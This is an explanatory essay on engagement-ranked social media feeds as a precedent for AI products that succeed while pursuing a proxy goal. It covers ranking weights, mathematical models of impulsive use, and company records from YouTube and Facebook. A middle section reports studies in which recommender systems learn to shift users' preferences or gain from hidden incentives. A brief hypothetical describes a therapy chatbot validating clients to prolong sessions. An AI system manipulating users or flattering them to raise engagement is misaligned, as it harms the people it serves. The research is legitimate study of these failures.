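# Engagement-optimized feeds as a precedent for AI products that succeed while pursuing the wrong goal

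## The argument from feeds, and how a feed is ranked

A social media feed is the stream of posts, videos and advertisements that a person scrolls through on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X. Software called a recommender system chooses and orders the items separately for each user. The large platforms rely mostly on engagement-based ranking, which puts first whatever the user is most likely to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching. Recorded behaviour of this kind is called engagement. Billions of people use such feeds, and advertising pays for them.

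Feeds are the obvious counterexample to try against the view that an AI product must already do roughly what its users want if millions of people choose it and could leave it for another. Feeds run on machine learning and have succeeded about as well as any consumer product, yet some people who build AI think that feeds are optimized for the wrong goal. A product might sell very well even if its goal is a near miss, meaning a goal close to helping the user that departs from it in some situations.

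Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wrote that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". He argued that the algorithms are extremely good at keeping people scrolling and clearly capture their short-term preferences, but do it by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". In an earlier tweet, quoted in the newsletter jasmi.news, he called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs".

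Altman states the view clearly but gives it little support, since he makes the remark in parentheses in an essay about superintelligence and offers no evidence. OpenAI still entered the business less than four months later, when it released Sora, a social app for AI-generated video, while professing worry about "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation", as O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*.

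Whether a feed is misaligned depends on whose wishes count. Paul Christiano, who pioneered work on aligning language models at OpenAI, calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. In practice, according to jasmi.news, the operator is usually the developer. By that standard, a feed that keeps people scrolling may be aligned with the platform. Altman meant a misalignment between the feed and its users, and giving the company better control over its software would not remove it.

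Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, defended the opposite view in February 2026, when he testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted a young woman who began using them as a child. Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "basic assumption" that people spend more time on a product when they get value from it. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said this can be true, but he did not think it applied to Instagram.

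The argument from feeds is really four claims, and somebody could accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. The proxy diverges from users' interests. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the thing people actually want, and here the proxy is engagement. Users' interests are what is good for users, or what they would choose on reflection.
2. The divergence does harm.
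3. The market keeps the proxy in place, even after the people who run the system know that it diverges. The short name for this is entrenchment.
4. The same would happen with AI assistants, the general-purpose language model products, such as ChatGPT, that answer requests and carry out tasks.

A feed could be somewhat worse than the one its users would pick without doing them measurable damage. It could also do real damage but lose its users to a better rival within a year, which would make the precedent reassuring. Zuckerberg disputes the divergence. He also testified that the existing science has not shown that social media causes mental health harm, which a person could believe while thinking that feeds serve people badly. In his sentence, Altman asserts divergence but does not address whether competition would correct it. Entrenchment probably matters most to anyone who trusts popular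 products to serve their users, because that trust depends on the market correcting mistakes. All three claims could be true of feeds without being true of assistants, which people use and pay for differently.

### From thousands of posts to one list

Platforms rank posts because people do not have time to see them all. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) reports that by 2016, before Instagram introduced its ranking algorithm, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. The simple alternative is a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. Many studies use it as a baseline, though it is also an algorithm with its own biases.

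A platform hosts far too many posts to score every one for every user, so ranking starts with a fast, rough step that cuts the pool down, typically to a few hundred candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the ranking code that X has made public, puts X's pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

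A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. It bases these estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts, and platforms have a lot of this data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, leaves a record on more than half a million videos. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, covering likes, replies and reposts, but also blocks, reports and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post. Most of these probabilities are small. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%.

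The next step turns many probabilities into one number. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Finally, the system sorts the candidates by score, highest first. X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and Facebook has used a similar formula. YouTube predicts how long the user will watch and combines that with an estimate of how much the user will value the video.

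Suppose a feed counts only two actions, a like with a weight of 1 and a reply with a weight of 10. Post A is a pleasant photograph. The model predicts a 0.10 probability that this user will like it and a 0.01 probability that they will reply. Post B is a provocative opinion, and the predicted probabilities are 0.04 for a like and 0.03 for a reply.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score |
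|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34 |

Post B ranks first, although users similar to this one are two and a half times as likely to like post A. This result depends on the weight given to replies. If that weight were 3, the two posts would tie at 0.13, and at any lower weight post A would rank first. The model learns the probabilities from data, but engineers choose the weights. The sum does not distinguish between a reply that thanks the author and one that insults them.

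The ratio of ten to one is realistic. In the working weights that X added to its public code on 13 August 2026, a reply has a weight of 5 and a like has a weight of 0.5. Antipov (2026) reported the addition in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times as valuable as a like"). These figures date quickly. Twitter, as X was then called, changed its weights soon after an earlier code release in 2023, for example, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*.

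The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not counts of what other people have done. A user's report of a post has a weight of −234, so a 0.001 probability that this viewer will report a post takes 0.234 off its score for this viewer. The story that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, comments in the code also explain that rare actions need large weights to affect the total at all. So the fact that a reply has ten times the weight of a like does not show that X values it ten times as much. In post A above, the like and the reply contribute the same amount, 0.10 each.

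After sorting the posts, X multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, and the score of an author's second post by 0.625 so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. If post B came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.34 to 0.255 and it would still rank above post A. If it were also that stranger's second post, its score would fall to about 0.16 and it would rank below post A. The software inserts advertisements last, and may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones.

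### Why platforms settle for a proxy

Platforms rank by engagement rather than by what users want partly for practical reasons. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people are glad they came, but it has no good way to connect either of those to the choice of one post at one moment. It can measure engagement within seconds, for every post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper "Feed Cards", which proposes labels for feeds similar to the window stickers on new cars, reports no known example of a platform that asks users after each item whether they liked it. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks because they had orders of magnitude more completed views.

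The other part is money, since advertisers pay for views or for actions such as clicks, and both rise with attention. The Feed Cards paper concludes that companies optimize feeds for advertisers first and users second. Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that this sort of account misdescribes the business, and that Meta does best over the long run if people have a good experience.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Replies may be a good enough measure of interest when nobody is optimizing for them, but software that searches thousands of posts for those most likely to get replies will also find posts that get replies for other reasons.

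Narayanan attributes online advertisements that show earwax and toenail fungus to the optimization of click rates. So few people click on any advertisement that a few morbidly curious people can make such an image successful, and the click rate does not measure how many others it disgusts.

Companies can catch some of this. In an A/B test, a platform gives a changed algorithm to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. If a feed keeps people on the app for two hours and leaves them feeling bad, fewer of them may open it the next day, and the test will detect the drop. This counts in favour of Zuckerberg's position, since platforms do check whether people come back. A/B tests are much worse at detecting when a user enjoys an app for six months and then decides that it has done them no lasting good. Few tests run that long, and the platform will have made many other changes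 in the meantime. When Facebook did run a long test on notifications, it found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A proxy can therefore drift from users' interests without anyone at the company intending it.

### Four ways of measuring users' interests

A researcher testing for divergence needs a measure of users' interests other than engagement. Revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, is not enough on its own. If whatever people click on counts as what they want, then a feed that predicts clicks serves them by definition. Deciding to keep an app for years is better evidence than lingering on a video, because people have had time to think about the decision. But it is still behaviour, and Lanier's question about addiction applies to it too. Researchers can use four other measures, each with a weakness.

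The most direct measure of what people want is stated preference, or what they say when asked. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and then scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. But people may describe the person they would like to be. jasmi.news observes that users claim to want to escape their echo chambers and then balk at posts from the other side. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, also warns that a feed built on stated values could do little more than echo a person's tastes.

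Considered valuation asks people to judge a product after they have used it and had time to reflect. Altman (2025) proposed a test of this kind for Sora in a blog post, writing that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives are better than they would have been without the app, and that OpenAI would change or withdraw the product if they did not. This comes closer to what people mean by their interests. But it asks users to compare their lives with how they would have lived without the app, which they never experienced, and a majority can be satisfied while a large minority is worse off. Altman also promised to help people who "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry", which leaves open what happens when what users want in the moment conflicts with their judgement after six months.

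A third approach is to check whether people want to use a product less than they do, and whether they take up tools that would help them do so. But people can want a limit and never set one. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in August 2026 in a case that several states had brought against Meta. He objected to a lawyer's emphasis on how few people used a feature that encourages young users to take breaks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Low take-up might mean that few teenagers want a break, but it might equally mean that they never found the setting, or that the ones who most need it are the least likely to turn it on. Wanting to cut down also does not prove that a product is bad for someone, since people say they want to work less too.

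Well-being covers mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction with life. Of the measures, it matters most to the claim of harm and is the hardest to trace to a feed, because so much else affects it. In the Los Angeles case, Meta did not dispute that the plaintiff had struggled with her mental health, but its lawyers pointed to a turbulent home life and argued that she had turned to the apps to cope. A correlation between heavy use and low mood is consistent with both Meta's account and the plaintiff's, and only an experiment that changes people's use can distinguish the two explanations. People also care about things other than well-being. For example, someone who follows a war closely may be sadder for it but still, on reflection, want to know what is happening.

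## Models of when maximizing engagement fails the user

Studies of real feeds can only measure users' interests imperfectly. In a mathematical model, a researcher can specify what is good for the user and then work out what happens when a platform maximizes engagement instead. The model can show what would have to be true of the content and the users for maximizing engagement to fail users, but not how often this happens on Instagram or TikTok.

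### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking, and the host, who wants the guests to be happy, refills it. The host may be right to refill it, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model aims only to make its users happy, and it goes wrong because it can observe only how much they consume.

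In the paper's model, the user has an impulsive self (system 1) and a deliberate self (system 2). The feed shows one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account how the impulsive self is likely to behave. Only the deliberate self's preferences count as the user's real ones, so "utility" here means something close to what the user values on reflection.

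Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have got from spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A session has two phases. At first the deliberate self is interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one leaves the user better off by v − W. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The overrun lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W, because they get nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding up the two phases gives:

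engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the user never opens the app, and engagement and utility are both zero.

More moreish content raises engagement and lowers utility, while a longer span raises both. Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1:

| Content | p | q | Engagement (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
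| Longer span | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| The most the user will accept | 0.91 | 0.80 | 15 | 0 |

If sessions lengthen from five items to six, the platform cannot tell from session length alone whether utility has risen to 12 or fallen to 9. If the platform can change only moreishness, sessions will lengthen until they reach 15 items, when the user gets nothing out of the app. If moreishness increases any further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case maximizing engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. They compare the sudden drop in use to people announcing that they are deleting their accounts, since these are often the people who used the app most.

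### When the two goals come apart

A real platform cannot set p, q and v independently, because it has to choose among existing kinds of content, each with its own combination of the three. The paper's main theorem applies to any such set of content. If the content that maximizes engagement gives the user less utility than the best content available, then it is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both.

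A long span with a low value can harm even a user who has no impulsive self, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In the example above, with p at zero, cutting v from 3 to 1.5 and raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the session to ten items and halve the utility to 5.

The theorem also implies that where neither condition holds, maximizing engagement serves the user well. A companion result covers menus that come close to this. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above α, and that the value of all content lies within β of some typical value v₀. Then a platform that maximizes engagement costs the user at most

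2β × (engagement with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 3 and the best content would hold the user for five items, the loss is at most about 0.66, out of a utility of roughly 10. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the misalignment is "not universal" and compare content of this kind to salad. Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, either. If the content that hooks people is also content they value more, a platform can raise both engagement and utility for a while before utility starts to fall.

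So the model doesn't determine whether a given feed is more like chips or salad. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) holds that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, impulsive processes, which would suggest that feeds are more like chips. But that is a generalization, and nobody could derive a value of p for TikTok from it.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to find out whether people are still interested or merely hooked. It could insert a break into the feed. Interested people will carry on after it, but hooked people may leave, so a lot of departures would point to high moreishness. It could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It could also count visitors as well as minutes spent, which A/B tests already allow.

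### What the freedom to quit guarantees

Users' freedom to quit, a common defence of feeds, does not ensure that they get the feed that is best for them. Suppose a platform could offer a user either of two feeds. The user would spend 20 minutes a day on feed X and, on reflection, value it at +10. They would spend 60 minutes a day on feed Y and, on reflection, value it at +2. Using neither is worth 0. The user would accept either feed over nothing, so a platform that maximizes time offers Y. The user is then 8 worse off than they would be with X, but has no reason to quit.

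Here, the freedom to quit rules out any feed with a negative considered value, which protects users from the worst products. But it does not ensure that they get the best feed, or even a good one. A platform with finer control over its content would look for a feed that held the user for longer than Y and was worth just over zero, as in the last row of the table above. It might be restrained by the fact that some people have better alternatives than others. If it pushed the feed's value close to zero for everyone, it would lose the people with something better to do, and total time on the platform might fall.

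Even the protection against negative value depends on the deliberate self choosing whether to visit and correctly predicting how the visit will go. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this self gets no chance to refuse when a friend shares a video that plays inside another app. Someone who regularly opens a feed for five minutes and stays for an hour is predicting badly, so they may keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off.

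Now suppose that a competitor offers feed X. It will win the user if the user chooses on reflection, knows roughly what each feed is worth, and loses less than 8 by switching. To keep the user, the first platform would have to offer a feed worth at least 10 minus that loss. Competition would raise the minimum from 0 to 10 if the user lost nothing by switching, and to 5 if the user lost 5. The platform would still pick the most time-consuming feed that met the new minimum, but the user would be better off than with Y.

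It is easy to think of reasons why the competitor might fail:

- The user may not be able to tell that X is better. The difference might take months to show, and Y is probably more absorbing on the first evening.
- The impulsive self may choose which icon to tap.
- Switching may cost more than 8, for example because the user's friends are all on Y.
- X holds the user for a third of the time. If advertisers pay by the minute, the competitor earns a third as much per user, and it has less to spend on engineers and creators. It also has a standing temptation to turn X into Y.

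The competitor could avoid the last of these by charging a subscription, since the user should be willing to pay up to 8 more for X than for Y. But it would then be charging while its rival was free. The user might also keep both apps and open Y each day after finishing with X. Competition therefore corrects the proxy when people compare products on reflection and can switch easily, and anyone who relies on competition has to show that these conditions hold.

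### Losing value without any impulse

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show that engagement can mislead a platform even if its users never act on impulse. In their model, the platform shows a user two items on each visit, and the user picks the one they value more, or neither. Popular items have a typical value of 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and −1 to everyone else, averaging zero across all users. If one person in a hundred loves niche items, that person values them at 99. The platform does not know who these people are and sees only users' choices.

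If niche lovers are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement by showing everybody two popular items every time. Users then choose something on 84% of visits. Replacing one popular item with a niche item lowers that rate to 76% for most people and raises it to nearly 100% for niche lovers. Niche lovers then get about fifty times as much out of a visit, but their rate can't exceed 100% because each click counts once, however much they like the item.

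The paper's alternative policy starts by showing everyone one item of each type. It keeps doing so for as long as the user's choices suggest that they might be a niche lover, and otherwise switches to popular items. The trial is short, because about nine in ten of the other users pass over the niche item on their first visit. What it costs depends on how much weight the platform gives to the future:

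| Weight of the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can therefore raise average utility by more than half without measuring it, while losing about a tenth of a percent of its engagement. An impatient platform, or one that judged the policy by a very short A/B test, would see engagement fall by more than 10% and probably drop the policy.

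The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumptions. In the model, the rarer niche lovers are, the more intensely they love niche items, so the average gain stays the same even if hardly anyone receives it. Almost everyone else loses slightly. The gain also shrinks as popular content gets better. If popular items had a typical value of 3, the paper's formula would give a gain of about 27%.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform that starts with no knowledge of what anyone values, and a smoother spread of tastes. Engagement and utility still diverged when few people liked niche items. The general lesson, that engagement can barely change even when value to users changes a lot, seems much more reliable than the 53% figure. Only experiments on live feeds can show how much a real platform would lose by ranking better.

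### What it takes to steer a feed

The users in these models take what the platform offers or leave. Real users also try to train their feeds. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* summarizes an experiment, run with researchers at MIT and Columbia, in which people changed what they engaged with to influence later recommendations. For example, a Spotify listener might skip a song they like so that the app does not recommend too many similar ones. This makes engagement harder to interpret, since a skip does not always mean dislike.

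*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when users benefit from trying to steer their recommendations. In its model, a user's deliberate self decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive self determines for how long. One example is a listener who opens a music app at work wanting calm music, but who also likes a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The app benefits from longer listening, so it has an incentive to play the singer. To get calm music, the listener has to refuse the singer's songs, giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

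If most other users are happy with the tempting item, refusing it is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead. Write r(b) for the reward from the better item and r(a) for the reward from the tempting one. The user has to care about more than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

future interactions. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer is worth 8, that means five interactions. If the singer is worth 9.5, it means twenty. Shirali calls this horizon the burden of alignment, and a user who falls short of it ends up serving the algorithm's goal. The formula implies that people will put up longest with recommendations that are only slightly worse than what they want. A feed that is a near miss is therefore the kind that users are least likely to correct, even though the small losses may add up over years.

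A low-effort way to signal disinterest makes steering easier. Suppose the app adds a button that takes the listener 1 unit of effort to press, and the singer's songs hold the listener for twice as long as calm ones. The required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because the listener can tell the app what they want without giving up as much music. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm interprets their behaviour perfectly, so steering is probably harder in practice. And a button helps only if the ranking software gives it enough weight.

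Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking longer by validating their feelings, even if this delayed their progress. A client would have to refuse that style of conversation repeatedly to get a more useful one.

### Changing users to make them easier to predict

All of these models treat people's tastes as fixed. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximize clicks will change those tastes as well as cater to them: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

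*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage and asks for evidence. Its author accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but doubts that current ones do, because changing people is hard and the gains might be tiny compared with those from matching their existing tastes. The author also distinguishes changing someone's preferences from giving them information. If YouTube introduces a user to a channel and the user then watches its later videos, the user has become more predictable but may want the same things as before.

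Much depends on how engineers train the system. Software trained to predict a user's response to one post at a time isn't rewarded for what the user does next month. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps, does reward it for later behavior. Platforms have used this method. According to the forum post, Facebook has at least experimented with it for notifications, and *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work by YouTube and Meta.

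*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether an incentive to change users is present, revealed or pursued. The incentive is *present* if changing users would improve the system's score, *revealed* if the training method would pick it up given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system acts on it. Russell's argument gives a reason to think that the incentive is present, but his conclusion requires that the system pursue it.

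Their experiments show how a change in training can reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between an action that gives 0.5 more reward now and one that gives 1 more in the next round. Programs that learned only from immediate rewards chose the immediate reward, as the researchers intended. The researchers then added an outer process that trained many programs at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs began to choose the action that increased the next round's reward, although the researchers had not changed the rewards.

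In a toy news recommender, the same outer process made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests change faster and by larger amounts. The researchers built the simulation so that showing someone a story always increases their interest in its topic. The result therefore shows that selection can amplify a drift in tastes, but not how strong that drift is in real people. A company that tries many versions of its feed and keeps the ones with the best long-run metrics is arguably running a slow outer process too. If so, it might end up selecting versions that change its users, even if each version ranks only one post at a time.

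Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows each user thirty political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan, an assumption based on research on real social media users. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks, and in the second half it collected clicks from a user who was now more partisan. It did not use this strategy on centrists because it had no way to shift their preferences.

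A much cruder policy did about as well. It recommended the first ten articles at random and then stayed with whichever source had got the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a mostly harmless one earned a similar reward. But the comparison supports the doubts in the forum post, because manipulation gained the system very little even in a world designed to make it possible.

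Carroll and colleagues compared a reinforcement learning recommender with one that looks only one step ahead, again on simulated users. The reinforcement learner scored 7.49 for engagement and the one-step system scored 5.71. When the researchers scored the same items by the users' original preferences, the reinforcement learner scored −0.08 and the one-step system scored 1.99. The reinforcement learner had moved users towards content they would originally have found worthless, and the one-step system had done so to a lesser degree.

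Carroll and colleagues could largely prevent this by penalizing the reinforcement learner when users' tastes moved away from where they started, or from where they would have gone under random recommendations. The original-preferences score rose to 6.21, but engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, compared with a fall of 0.12% in the model of popular and niche items. A platform that has overlooked what some users love can fix this with little loss of engagement, but one that gets its engagement by changing people has to give up much of it.

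Nobody in this line of work has shown that a deployed feed has learned to change its users to make them easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues (2022) chose a set-up in which the system would act on the incentive to do so, and wrote that researchers had yet to measure how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The evidence that recommendations can influence people is better. In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), recommendation cues shifted people's preferences among songs, particularly when they trusted the system. But a system can influence people without having learned to do so to make them more predictable. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023), call the evidence mixed on the broader worry that feeds draw people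 into filter bubbles and rabbit holes, and complain that almost every paper uses different definitions.

Russell's claim would be hard to prove from outside a company. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its users' malleability if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what users later want. To test this, a researcher would need to retrain the system, or a good copy of it, on users whose tastes don't change. The argument from feeds doesn't depend on Russell's claim, however, because engagement can diverge from users' interests even when their tastes stay the same.

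## What the companies' own records show

The platforms in these models can observe only what their users do. Real companies also survey users, run experiments that last for months, and argue about the results. Their records can show whether staff noticed engagement diverging from users' interests and what they did next.

Nearly all of these records were made public by people who had a motive for releasing them. Companies describe some tests in blog posts, usually to announce an improvement. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed a large collection of internal documents in 2021. Lawyers suing the platforms have obtained others through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Gizmodo, which published some of the leaked documents, called them an "unfiltered, if fragmented" look at Facebook's ranking. A memo is good evidence of what its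 author believed on a certain date, and a record of a decision can show what the company gave up and what it got in return. But a plaintiff has no reason to quote a memo that reports no problems, so readers can't tell from the documents how typical they are. An employee's alarming analysis may also be mistaken.

### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

In 2011 YouTube's recommender system maximized clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that machine learning increased views, but users often hopped from one video to another instead of finishing long ones. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations that year, later gave an example in a post for YouTube. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries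 another video of the same sort, and then another, and a system that counts clicks records each one as a success.

YouTube switched its recommendations to watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted a large drop in its main metric because it thought the metric was wrong, which is some evidence that a successful proxy can be replaced. But watch time also suited the business. YouTube's 2012 explanation noted that households still watched several hours of television a day, and that more viewing would bring its partners more revenue. It also said that if viewers are watching more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Zuckerberg made much the same assumption in court fourteen years later. YouTube was now ranking videos by what they added to the whole viewing session, and in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions lengthen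 both when content gets better and when it only gets harder to stop watching.

*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow's milder complaint was that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube says that it changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it measures partly with surveys. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how everyone else would have answered.

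Surveys come closer to users' interests than watch time does, but they produce much less data. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of how platforms use them, and is based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Five of the seven were using surveys about individual posts or videos. One reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. People also tend to rate everything four or five out of five. YouTube has tried to address this with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

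YouTube could satisfy every viewer and still recommend videos it considers inaccurate or harmful. Fans of extreme channels like what they watch. Bergen and Shaw describe a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had more than thirty likes for every dislike. Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore employs people to rate the accuracy and potential harm of videos, and in 2019 it began demoting those that come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. This change overrides what some viewers say they want, so it isn't simply a better measure of their interests.

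In a September 2026 interview, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that the company aims for long-term value to the user, that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", and that the metrics' weights vary by person, by device and from one moment to the next. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* points out that another YouTube employee conducted the interview and that no supporting data came with it. YouTube has given up the assumption that more watching means happier viewers, but outsiders can't tell how much weight it now gives a survey answer compared with an extra ten minutes of viewing.

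### Facebook: from time spent to "meaningful" interactions

Facebook started by using likes, comments and shares to rank posts. *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos* (Wang and Zhuo, 2015) explains that users had told the company that posts could matter to them even when they didn't want to react publicly. Facebook therefore began to also consider how long people spent on a story.

Time spent was also a company-wide goal. A selection of Meta documents published by the Mississippi Attorney General, who is suing the company, includes a December 2015 list of Zuckerberg's goals, one of which was to increase time spent by 12% over three years. A document from November 2016 gives the "overall goal" as total time spent by teenagers. In the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company once had such goals but said "we changed that", according to Good Morning America.

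Whether this settles the matter depends on what counts as a goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels: the targets of a company or team, the results a team must show over six to twelve months, the measures used to decide whether to launch a change after a test of a week or two, and the predictions inside the ranking formula. A company could stop using time spent as a company or team target and still use it at the other three levels.

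In January 2018, Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would give priority to posts that start conversations and "meaningful interactions". Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice. He cited research that passively watching video was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the leaked documents. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them, and Zuckerberg defends the business with the same argument.

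The new metric was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to choose its weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and estimated how much more the people who received them would post. So the weights partly reflected what would keep people posting. For early 2018 they included:

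| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare, for example one with at least five different words | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word insult was therefore worth 9 points, compared with 1 point for a like before this adjustment.

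The change worked for the business, slowing the fall in comments and raising the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their feeds.

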